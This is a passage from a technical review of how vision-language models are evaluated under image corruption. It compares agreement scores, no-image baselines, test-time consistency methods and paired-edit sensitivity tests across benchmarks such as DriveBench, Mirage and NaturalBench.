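The method needs several neural networks and works well only when the agreement points lie close to a line. The tester can check this without labels for the shifted images, which is an advantage over most such estimates. The method failed this check on microscope images of tissue from different hospitals and on wildlife photographs from different camera traps, where its average errors were about 5 points.

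*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applied the method to large pretrained models after further training on a task. The average relative error was about 5% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but 15% on ImageNet-C, even excluding corruptions where agreement did not follow a clear line.

Measuring agreement has little practical use for artificial corruptions, because a tester with labels for the clean images can normally reuse them for the corrupted copies and measure accuracy directly. It is more useful when the shifted images are new photographs.

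### Ranking answers and ranking models

Even if each model's stable answers are more likely to be right than its unstable ones, the more stable of two models can be less accurate overall. Suppose a model keeps 90% of its answers stable, and is right on 60% of those and 30% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 57%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 71% of its answers stable in the NaturalBench test but was 79% accurate, so ranking the two models by stability would put the less accurate one first.

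LLaVA-1.5, an older and much weaker model, had the lowest flip rate in the NaturalBench test, and GPT-4o, with an accuracy of 81.6%, had the highest. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive to changes in the image.

Differences in stability among one model's answers mostly reflect which questions are hard for it, because its answering tendencies stay the same. Those tendencies also vary when the comparison is between models. One model may default to "yes" when the image is unclear, while another relies on fine details that a small shift disturbs.

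Consistency can still help rank models. In *Ranked from Within*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) ranked 32 vision-language models on nine benchmarks without labels. They had each model answer every question five more times, with some randomness, and measured how similar these answers were to its original one. The resulting rankings had an average rank correlation with the accuracy rankings of 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the similarity measure. Ranking models by the probability they gave to the least likely token in their answers did slightly better, at 0.76. Ranking them by accuracy on other benchmarks reached only 0.60.

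The averages combine tests with very different results. Consistency ranked the models well on questions about charts, with correlations of about 0.90, but on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59. Tu and colleagues did not alter the images and left that to future work, so their results are stronger evidence for consistency under random sampling than for agreement under corruption.

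They also tried labeling just 50 questions. On four benchmarks, this gave an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for consistency. Anyone who can label 50 questions therefore gains little by ranking models on consistency alone, at least on tests like these.

### Whether raising agreement raises accuracy

If instability caused errors, making a model more stable should make it more accurate. The test-time consistency method by Chou and colleagues, mentioned earlier, allows a check because it uses no correct answers. For each test case, it works as follows:

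1. The model answers several versions of the case, such as restyled copies of one photograph.
2. A program groups answers with similar wording and takes the most common answer in the largest group as the consensus.
3. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that every version becomes more likely to produce the consensus and the word probabilities for the versions become more alike.
4. After each adjustment, the model answers again, and the program keeps the step at which the answers are most similar.

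The table shows the results on the three MM-R³ tasks, in percent.

| Task | Model | Consistency, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | LLaVA-1.5 | 48.6 → 79.1 | 36.2 → 39.6 |
| | LLaVA-Next | 49.2 → 85.2 | 42.9 → 44.7 |
| | Qwen2-VL | 65.8 → 93.6 | 66.7 → 72.1 |
| Restyled images | LLaVA-1.5 | 19.0 → 33.9 | 9.6 → 17.9 |
| | LLaVA-Next | 55.3 → 91.9 | 17.6 → 18.7 |
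| | Qwen2-VL | 61.7 → 99.1 | 21.1 → 22.6 |
| Hidden objects | LLaVA-1.5 | 65.6 → 72.1 | 16.1 → 31.0 |
| | LLaVA-Next | 32.1 → 95.2 | 30.2 → 32.3 |
| | Qwen2-VL | 34.6 → 99.5 | 29.1 → 30.4 |

The method raised accuracy in all nine cases, but larger gains in consistency tended to come with smaller gains in accuracy. The rank correlation between the two is −0.83, and the two largest gains in accuracy came with the two smallest gains in consistency. Nine results from three models are too few to establish a rule, but they do not support treating a rise in agreement as an equal rise in accuracy.

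The consensus step helps explain the small gains. Suppose a model correctly identifies an office in three of four restyled copies of an image, but its answer for the fourth is "living room." Changing all four answers to the consensus corrects the error. If three of the four answers are "living room" instead, the same procedure removes the only right answer. Consistency rises from 50% to 100% in both cases. Qwen2-VL gained most on reworded questions, where it was already right two-thirds of the time, though LLaVA-1.5 does not follow this pattern.

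Training with correct answers led to much higher accuracy than the test-time method. On hidden objects, the earlier supervised training for MM-R³ brought LLaVA-1.5 to 75% consistency and 64% accuracy. The test-time method reached 72% consistency with less than half that accuracy.

The method may also help on unaltered inputs. Chou and colleagues adjusted the models using reworded questions, then tested them on the original questions of another dataset, OKVQA. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 58.6% for Qwen2-VL and from 54.7% to 56.1% for LLaVA-Next, but fell from 55.1% to 54.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

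Other methods also aim for stability. Jung and colleagues identify patterns in a model's internal activations that accompany flips, then weaken those patterns so that the model returns to its clean answer. If the clean answer was wrong, a successful correction restores the error. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) instead trains a model so that its internal representation of an image varies less when the image changes. In its tests, this variation and the rate of hallucinations both grew as the changes became stronger. The damage to the image could cause both, so this result doesn't by itself show that the variation causes hallucinations, but the paper also presents evidence from interventions.

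Training for agreement also makes stability a weaker sign of correctness. After the test-time adjustment, nearly all of Qwen2-VL's wrong answers about restyled images were stable too, so checking for answers that change would no longer catch them.

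## Stable answers that do not depend on the image

A model that answers "yes" to every question has an agreement score of 1 under every corruption. If "yes" is correct for half of the questions, the model's accuracy is 50%, and it would be the same with blank images.

The chance level can be used to detect a model that always gives the same answer, because its answers to unrelated images also match every time, but not a model that answers from the question alone. Suppose each image has its own question, and the model says "yellow" when asked the color of a banana and "four" when asked how many wheels a car has. No corruption can change these answers, so agreement is perfect. But shuffling them between images pairs "yellow" with "four", so the chance level is low and the perfect agreement looks like robustness. To detect such a model, the tester needs its no-image answers, which are its answers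 to the same questions without an image or with a blank one.

### Falling back on the usual answer

Few models ignore the image completely. More often, a model uses the image while it is clear, and relies more on the question and on what is usually true as the image gets worse. If thick fog hides the color of a fire engine and the question is about that color, the model may say "red" because most fire engines are red. The agreement score counts this answer as stable if the clean answer was "red" and as a flip if it was "yellow", even though the fog hid the color in both cases.

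Let $B$ be the share of questions on which the clean answer equals the no-image answer, and let $\lambda$ be the share on which a corruption makes the model fall back on its no-image answer. If the model falls back equally often whether or not the two answers are equal, and otherwise keeps its clean answer, then

$$A=1-\lambda(1-B).$$

Suppose fog makes a model fall back half the time. Its agreement is 0.95 if $B$ is 0.9, but only 0.65 if $B$ is 0.3. Even if the fog hides the whole image, agreement does not fall below $B$. Real models also make new errors on corrupted images, so the formula is only a rough guide.

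### How blur shifts the balance

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested this mechanism with pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle instead of a parrot on the shoulder. Their main set had 500 such pictures. For each model, they kept only the pictures where the model preferred the expected answer ("parrot") without the image, which left about 400. They then gave the model the picture and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "parrot" or to "eagle".

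On clean images, the eleven open models preferred the answer that matched the image in 64 to 82% of cases. The other 18 to 36% of their answers were wrong before any corruption, and blur would probably leave most of them unchanged.

Vankadaru and DuTell then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted the model

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{picture's answer})}{1-P(\text{picture's answer})}=a\ln\tau-b\,\pi+c.$$

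Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, which is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for a blur of width $\sigma$, and $\pi$ is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer when it has no image. Both weights were clearly positive for ten of the eleven models, but the effect of $\pi$ was uncertain for Gemma-3-12B. The two effects were additive, so blur pushed models towards the expected answer whether the expectation was weak or strong. In the seven fits where the damage was set at the image size the model receives, the strongest blur cut the share of picture-based answers by 20 to 48 percentage points. Clarity also mattered for the commercial models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

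Together, clarity and expectation explained only 3 to 10% of the deviance on pictures left out of the fit, which is far too little to predict whether a particular answer will change.

Three of the eleven models shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels, which removes most of a blur applied to a larger original. For these models, $a$ was close to zero when Vankadaru and DuTell corrupted the original image and about 0.3 when they corrupted the shrunken one. A high agreement score under blur may therefore mean only that the preprocessing removed the blur.

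The damage also has to reach the part of the picture that the answer depends on. On strongly blurred pictures, restoring only the surprising object raised the share of picture-based answers by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models tested, while restoring an equal area elsewhere made little difference. If an answer stays the same despite a drop of water in the corner of the lens, the drop may simply have covered nothing important.

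### Driving questions with black images

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models 1,261 questions about street scenes. The questions cover what nearby objects are doing (perception), what they will do next (prediction), what the car should do (planning) and how the car will move (behavior). The benchmark, DriveBench, has 15 corruptions, including rain, a blocked lens, a dead camera and video compression. They also replaced the images with black ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers and their explanations against reference answers, from 0 to 100.

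The table gives the scores of seven models on the two open-ended tasks, with the average over the corruptions in the middle of each group.

| Model | Prediction: clean / corrupted / black | Planning: clean / corrupted / black |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.9 / 39.6 / 37.8 | 57.0 / 54.8 / 41.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 |
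| Phi-3.5 | 45.1 / 38.2 / 4.9 | 31.9 / 28.4 / 46.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 35.1 / 35.9 / 28.4 | 45.3 / 44.4 / 27.6 |
| DriveLM | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 |
| Dolphins | 32.7 / 29.9 / 40.0 | 52.9 / 53.8 / 61.0 |

GPT-4o kept about 95% of its clean-image score on these tasks without seeing the images. Corruption generally made little difference. Across twelve models and four tasks, the score on corrupted images was at least 90% of the clean score in 38 of the 48 combinations.

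Xie and colleagues write that scores with black images are also close to clean scores across tasks and models. This is true of GPT-4o but too strong as a general statement. The black-image score reached 90% of the clean score in only 26 of the 48 combinations, and on prediction several models collapsed. (Prediction has only 61 questions, so its scores are less certain than those for planning, which has 600.)

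Under the same corruptions, people's scores on the multiple-choice questions fell by about a fifth, from 47.7 to 38.3 on perception and from 69.5 to 54.1 on behavior. People did not write the explanations that the grader rewards, so their scores can't be compared with the models', but the drop shows that the corruptions hid information that mattered for answering.

The models' steady scores are partly due to the grader. In one example, an answer got 86 points when the grader had only the answer and the reference, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it also had a description of the object. A grader that has little information about the scene may well accept general advice, such as keeping a safe distance.

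Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions avoids this problem. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the perception questions correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, and LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 50.0% correctly with both. The questions name the camera and the object's position in the frame, and a model can use these to guess how a car is moving. But Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5%. Random guessing among the three options would give 33%, so these two models probably often declined to choose one when the image was black.

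LLaVA-1.5 comes close to the model that always says "yes". It answered "Going ahead" under every corruption, whatever the scene, even though the version with 7 billion parameters identified weather corruptions about 70% of the time when asked directly. In the dataset that DriveBench is drawn from, going straight is the correct answer to about 79% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement, so a model that always gave that answer would look accurate there. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers in the questions they selected for DriveBench.

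DriveBench measures correctness, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement. GPT-4o's answers may have changed more than its accuracy did.

### Evidence that corrupted images still help

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. They tested five newer models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer on four sets of driving questions under glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens.

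On DrivingVQA, a set of questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. On NuScenes-QA-mini, which asks about objects, counts and directions, glare alone lowered accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 38.0% to 29.8% for Gemma4-E4B and from 44.5% to 37.2% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. A tester who used only DrivingVQA would have missed the harm that glare can do.

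Mammen and colleagues argue that models still make some use of corrupted images. Their evidence is an uncertainty score that factors in how much the important parts of the image contributed to an answer. On corrupted images from NuScenes-QA-mini, this score still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though usually less well than on clean images. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC was 0.67 on clean images and between 0.60 and 0.65 on corrupted ones. This is fairly weak evidence, because the score also includes the model's ordinary uncertainty, which can predict errors without using the image. Comparing accuracy on corrupted images with accuracy on no image would be a more direct test, but the study did not test models without images.

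DriveBench includes a test with black images, and some of its results support the same conclusion. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 43.5 on prediction with corrupted images and 5.6 with black ones, so the corrupted images either gave it some information about the scene or at least kept it from declining to answer. The two studies are therefore compatible. Some models use whatever information remains in a corrupted image and others hardly use even a clean one, though this depends heavily on the questions.

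Mammen and colleagues also warn against trusting stable accuracy. DriveFusionQA-4B, a model trained to answer driving questions, was 1 to 2.4 points more accurate on NuScenes-QA-mini under each corruption than on clean images, while its uncertainty score became worse at identifying errors.

### Accuracy without any image

Models often answer as if they had an image when they have none. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, an instruction common in benchmark prompts, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

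Asadi and colleagues then measured accuracy without images as a share of accuracy with images. Across six benchmarks, this ratio averaged 70 to 80% for each of four models. By benchmark, it ranged from 60 to 99% and was highest on medical questions. The following percentages and ratios are calculated from the paper's counts of questions that some models answered correctly without images.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: no image / image | Ratio | Gemini 3 Pro: no image / image | Ratio |
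|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 | 71% | 32.1 / 68.8 | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 | 67% | 37.9 / 77.8 | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 47.9 / 76.0 | 63% | 44.6 / 81.0 | 55% |

Asadi and colleagues state that, in every case, accuracy without the image was greater than the accuracy the image added. But on the two medical and biological benchmarks, the image added more accuracy than Gemini 3 Pro had without it. The counts may come from different runs.

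The ratio also includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, guessing is right half the time, so a model that is right 70% of the time with images would have a ratio of 71% (50/70) even if the question's wording gave no clue to the answer.

In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it was more accurate than all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This model can't receive an image, so with greedy decoding its agreement score would be exactly 1 under every corruption.

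Other tests need the image, but not much of it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The models were right 94 to 98% of the time with the image. Without it, Gemma-3-12B was right 57% of the time and the others 50 or 51%, which is no better than guessing. When Lan and colleagues covered three-quarters of the image in black, accuracy was still 76 to 81%. Mixing in heavy random noise lowered accuracy further, to between 54 and 75%.

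Lan and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is not very sensitive to the loss of visual detail. The remaining quarter of a photograph may still show the object. It may also show enough of a kitchen to make a sink likely, in which case the model's answer depends on the image but not on the sink itself. A tester can't detect this reliance from the model's answers without an image, and has to change what the picture shows.

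### Measuring losses against what the image adds

Saxena and colleagues used no-image accuracy to put the effects of corruption in proportion. They call the difference between clean accuracy and no-image accuracy the visual gain, and divide the loss from corruption by it:

$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{no-image accuracy}}.$$

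At 100%, the corrupted image is worth no more than a missing one. Above 100%, it does more harm than having no image.

Across their nine models, the average visual gain was 46.7 percentage points on MMBench, a test of general perception, but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The same loss to corruption is therefore usually a larger share of the visual gain on MMMU-Pro. Gemma-3-12B lost an average of about 2.8 points to corruption on MMBench and about 2.6 on MMMU-Pro, which are 6% and 24% of what the image adds on those tests.

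If the visual gain is small, corruption has little accuracy to remove. Qwen3-VL-4B had a clean accuracy of 31.5% on MMMU-Pro and would have had 24.4% without the images. Its average accuracy over the 133 corrupted settings was about half a percentage point higher than on clean images, which is two or three questions out of 532. This result is very weak evidence of how well the model copes with corruption.

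### Reporting agreement in two groups

Unlike calculating the visual gain, comparing clean answers with no-image answers does not require knowing the correct answers. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used such a comparison to label open models' answers to medical and college-level questions. They called an answer "mirage-like" if the model chose the same answer with and without the image and used similar words. They called it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it was unsure or could not answer, and ambiguous if the model confidently gave a different answer.

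Reading the questions is a poor substitute for collecting a model's answers without the image. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the examples with mirage-like answers.

The tester can use the same comparison to correct an agreement score by running the model once more on each question, without the image. Agreement is then reported separately for questions where the clean answer matches the no-image answer and for those where it differs. With 29 corruptions, this takes 31 runs per question instead of 30. The next table shows the results for two invented models on 100 questions.

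| Clean and no-image answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 60 questions, agreement 0.95 | 20 questions, agreement 0.95 |
| Different | 40 questions, agreement 0.55 | 80 questions, agreement 0.75 |
| All questions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The overall scores are identical, but model A changes its answer on almost half of the questions where the image made a difference, and model B on only a quarter. Model A matches model B overall because 60 of its answers on clean images are the same as those it would give without the image.

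The tester can also check what the changed answers became. Under one corruption, model A changes 18 of the 40 answers in the lower group. If 14 of the 18 become the no-image answer, the model is mostly falling back on usual answers. If they become other answers, it is more likely misreading the damaged image.

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter way to compare several models' accuracy, by removing every question that any of the models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left only 23 to 26% of the questions in the three benchmarks they cleaned. The models may have answered many of the removed questions correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. Unlike this method, reporting two groups keeps all the questions and needs no labels.

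### Limits of the no-image comparison

A model's clean answer can equal its no-image answer even when it saw the object clearly, because the object was ordinary. For example, a model that says "red" without an image may also have clearly seen a red fire engine. On a balanced yes-or-no test, a model with perfect vision that says "yes" whenever the image is missing would have half of its questions in the "same" group. Stability on the questions in that group is therefore uninformative, and the group's size does not measure how often the model ignores the image.

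There is some direct evidence that models do use the information in ordinary pictures. Vankadaru and DuTell traced how information moves from the image through the network to the answer, and found that it takes much the same route whether the picture matches or contradicts the model's expectation. Disabling the 20 parts of the network that contribute most to the answer the picture supports weakened that answer by a similar amount in both cases.

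The "different" group is also mixed, because attaching any image can change how a model answers, even if the model does not use what the image shows. This is why Ben-Levi and colleagues treat their ambiguous cases as undecidable and leave them out. A tester could check by asking the same question about an unrelated photograph. If the model gives the same answer as it did for the clean image, that answer probably does not come from the clean image.

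The way the tester removes the image also affects the answers. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without comment. Since a corruption test does not tell the model that the image is damaged, leaving the prompt unchanged is the better comparison. Even then, a model may respond differently to a missing image than to an unreadable one. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it without an image, but chose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly noise. For these models, answers given without an image poorly predict answers given with a very noisy one.

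Some models decline to answer without an image, as Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B probably did on DriveBench. Counting a refusal as a different answer would put all of their questions in the "different" group, including those with a very predictable answer, so it is better to report refusals separately. With random sampling, a model may also give several different answers to the same question without an image. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a scan that did not exist, it gave a range of diagnoses. To get a single answer, the tester can use greedy decoding or take the most common of several answers.

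Splitting the questions also leaves fewer in each group. An agreement of 0.55 on 40 questions under one corruption has a standard error of about 0.08, so model A's true value could easily be 0.45 or 0.65. As with the share of right answers kept, it is best to compare two models on the same questions, in this case those where removing the image changes both models' answers.

The method is of little use for captions. Without an image, a model given a prompt such as "Describe this image" will refuse or invent a scene, and its answer will rarely match the clean caption. But the chance level already shows when a model falls back on a standard caption.

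## Corruptions that should change the answer

An agreement score uses the clean answer as the standard for the corrupted image too. This makes sense only if the corruption leaves the right answer unchanged. If $o(x,q)$ is the right answer to question $q$ about image $x$, the assumption is

$$o(T(x),q)=o(x,q).$$

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the same assumption for image classifiers. They also allow for a "garbage class" of images that nobody can label. A corruption may therefore preserve the right answer, change it, or make the question unanswerable. An agreement score gives a model full credit for keeping its answer in all three cases.

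### Which questions survive a corruption

Whether the assumption holds depends on the question as much as on the corruption. MMCBench uses versions of all six corruptions in this table.

| Corruption | Answer probably survives | Answer may not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy blur | Is there a car? | What is the number plate? |
| Low resolution | Is it day or night? | How many people are at the bus stop? |
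| Cutout | Is this indoors? | What is the man holding? |
| Jigsaw | Is there a bus? | What is to the left of the bus? |
| Rotation | What color is the bus? | Which way does the arrow point? |
| Edge drawing | How many wheels can you see? | What color is the bus? |

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) uses a Gaussian blur with a radius of 30, which removes fine detail but keeps the overall structure of the image. A viewer can usually still find a car in the blurred image but can't read its license plate.

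In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that defocus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 77.9% to 54.2% on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in photographs, but only from 79.3% to 75.7% on science questions with pictures. People may still have been able to read some of the blurred text, so missing evidence may not explain all of the larger drop.

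Covering part of an image mainly affects answers about objects that are present. In the POPE test by Lan and colleagues, LLaVA found 92% of the objects in intact photographs, 78% when half of the photograph was black and 61% when three-quarters was black. Its accuracy on questions about absent objects stayed at 95% or above. The answer key still listed "yes" for every object in the original photograph, but the black area probably covered some of them completely, making "no" a reasonable answer.

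Sometimes the right answer also depends on whether the question is about the scene or the picture. If cutout hides one of three dogs, there are still three dogs in the scene but only two in the picture. A model that answers "three" has either guessed or detected a part of the third dog that was left uncovered.

Captions are the hardest case, because a faithful description of a corrupted image will often mention the corruption. "A street in thick fog" is a better caption for a foggy copy than "a street", and a good caption of a jigsaw image would say that the pieces are shuffled. These details lower the agreement with the clean image's caption.

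### Refusals count as changed answers

If fog hides a number plate, the best answer is that the plate is unreadable. An exact-match agreement score counts this answer as a mismatch, the same as an incorrect plate number. A model that guesses can only score higher, because some of its guesses will match the clean answer.

MiniGPT v2, which is last in both of MMCBench's caption rankings, is probably an example. Zhang and colleagues attribute its low image-to-caption score to such refusals. They would lower its output-only score too, since a refusal has little in common with a caption. The model probably did caption most of the clean images, because if it had also refused those, the refusals would have matched each other and the output-only score would have been high.

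MiniGPT v2's refusals do not seem to have been very selective. On the random images, its average output-only similarity was 0.45 under heavy corruption and 0.48 under light corruption, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for CogVLM. A model that refused only when it could not make out the image should score much higher under light corruption than under heavy corruption. MiniGPT v2 may therefore deserve a low rank, but a model with good reasons for every refusal would lose points in the same way.

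Most models have the opposite problem and keep the same answer after the image no longer supports it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models on twelve benchmarks while blurring the images in seven steps. Many answers stayed the same through all seven steps, even when the outlines of objects had disappeared, and the models did not consistently decline to answer. On RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE questions about objects, accuracy fell from 92.7% on clean images to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were right.

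That last figure should be compared with the 92.7% of all clean answers that were right, because an answer that never changed is also the clean answer. Surviving the blur therefore gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. Stability was more informative under the milder changes that Rosenfeld and colleagues made.

The prompt affects how often a model declines to answer. *HalluPrism* (2026) instructs models to answer POPE questions with only "Yes" or "No", so a model that follows the instruction has to guess when it can't see. For VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the prompt tells the model to say "unanswerable" if the image is too unclear. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model declines a question on its own and whether it says "no" when asked if the question is answerable. A corruption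 test should measure whether the model declines on its own, because users rarely ask if a question is answerable.

### Wrong answers that corruption puts right

An agreement score also counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a failure, as with the three dogs in the fog. In Bench-C, about 5% of answers changed this way. Sometimes there are enough of these corrections to raise a model's overall accuracy. Xing and colleagues tested three models on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, and got these accuracies, in percent.

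| Image | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.3 | 26.5 | 61.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.2 | 29.8 | 57.5 |
| Motion blur | 24.4 | 25.2 | 56.6 |
| Defocus blur | 24.4 | 25.7 | 56.5 |
| Snow | 24.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Fog | 24.8 | 30.7 | 61.6 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored higher with every corruption than on clean images, by 1.08 points on average. LLaVA-1.6 gained 4.2 points in fog, so at least 4.2% of its answers must have changed from wrong to right. Its exact-match agreement in fog therefore can't be above 0.958. The actual share of answers that changed from wrong to right is probably larger, since some right answers will have become wrong.

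More concentrated attention on an image does not reliably lead to better answers. Xing and colleagues measured how widely LLaVA-1.5's attention was spread over the images in ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and found that corruption generally made it more concentrated. They suggest that corruption can help a model focus on the parts that matter. But the model's accuracy on the questions with images rose by less than a point with noise or blur, and fell by about 1.4 points with snow or fog.

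The gains are also small. If Xing and colleagues used MathVista's usual subset of 1,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5's average gain is about 11 questions. Both LLaVA models started with low accuracy that had little room to fall, whereas Qwen2.5-VL lost 4.6 points on average. There must also be an error in how the evaluation program read or graded answers, because Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0% on the ScienceQA questions with images after Xing and colleagues repaired the corrupted images with restoration software. The results are good evidence that corruption does not always lower accuracy, but weaker evidence that it raises accuracy.

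### Classifiers that ignore changes in content

A model can also make the opposite error, giving the same answer when the image's content has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) provides a theory of this error for image classifiers. It calls a change to an image "semantic" if it changes the answer of an oracle, such as a human judge, and "nuisance" if it does not. A classifier should respond to semantic changes and ignore nuisance ones. Most work on adversarial examples looks for classifiers that respond to nuisance changes, but this paper looks for classifiers that ignore semantic ones, which it calls excessive invariance.

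Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. For each image, it computes some numbers that determine the class and many others that play no part. They took the deciding numbers from one image and the rest from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new picture. The new picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first. The first image and the new picture would therefore get a perfect agreement score.

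The classifier's error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of the standard network VGG19. A search for similar pictures also worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't be run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards correct labels but doesn't encourage the network to use more than a few highly predictive features.

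A classifier can change its answer when it should keep it, or keep its answer when it should change it, and Tramèr and colleagues show that reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose the classifier has to keep its answer under every change up to a certain size. If the limit is low, larger harmless changes may still alter the answer, but a high limit forces the classifier to ignore some changes that turn the object into something else. Avoiding this would require a measure of size that ranks every harmless change below every meaningful one, and they prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Severity levels have the same weakness, since the same level of blur can erase a number plate but barely affect the car.

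One study tested classifiers on handwritten digits that had been altered slightly to turn one digit into another, such as a 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled the altered images, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the correct original label for at least 87% of the test digits, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

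| Changes within the limit | People saw a new digit | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by a program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

A classifier that never changed its answer would get the same figures in the last column. The guarantee of a stable answer is correct, but it applies to cases where the right answer had changed.

Classifiers trained for robustness did worse on these digits than one without such training. On the 37 successful changes made by the program, the ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, and five robust ones between 8% and 27%, although three of the five were not designed for this type or size of change. The changes were designed to expose this mistake in digit classifiers, so the figures don't measure how often vision-language models make it. But they are a reason for caution when training a model to give the same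 answer to altered images, as some of the methods described earlier do.

### Pairing corruptions with edits that change the answer

A better test therefore pairs each corruption with an edit that must change the answer. For a question about left and right, the tester can mirror the image. For a question about a number plate, they can replace the digits. The test then gives two results:

- stability, $S$: the share of answers that stay the same when the right answer does;
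- sensitivity, $D$: the share of answers that change when the right answer does.

A model that always says "yes" has $S=1$ and $D=0$. A model that chooses at random between two options has $S=D=0.5$. Both have $S+D-1=0$, as does any model that changes its answer equally often whether or not the right answer has changed. The sum is useful, but a tester should also report $S$ and $D$ separately, because a user may care more about one of them.

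The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, only that it changes. A model could therefore pass with every answer wrong, by answering "left" when the correct answer is "right" and vice versa.

*NaturalBench* (2024) measures sensitivity with pairs of similar photographs instead of edits. Its developers searched for pairs in which CLIP or a similar model matched one photograph with the other's caption. ChatGPT then read the two captions and wrote questions with a different answer for each photograph. Two people answered each question from the photograph, with "Unanswerable" as a third option. The developers kept the question only if both people chose the expected answer.

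The benchmark reports how often a model is right on both photographs for the same question. Each question has only two possible answers, and the correct one differs between the photographs, so a model that gives the same answer twice is right exactly once. If $a$ is the model's overall accuracy and $b$ is the share of questions on which it is right both times, the share on which it repeats its answer is $2(a-b)$. The last column of the table uses this formula and assumes that models always chose one of the two answers.

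| | Overall accuracy | Right on both photos | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 59% |
| BLIP-2 (Flan T5 3B) | 56.2% | 14.0% | 84% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% |

BLIP-2 scores below chance in the middle column because it gives the same answer to both photographs more often than random guessing would. For all five models, nearly every error comes from giving the same answer twice, and they almost never get both photographs wrong.

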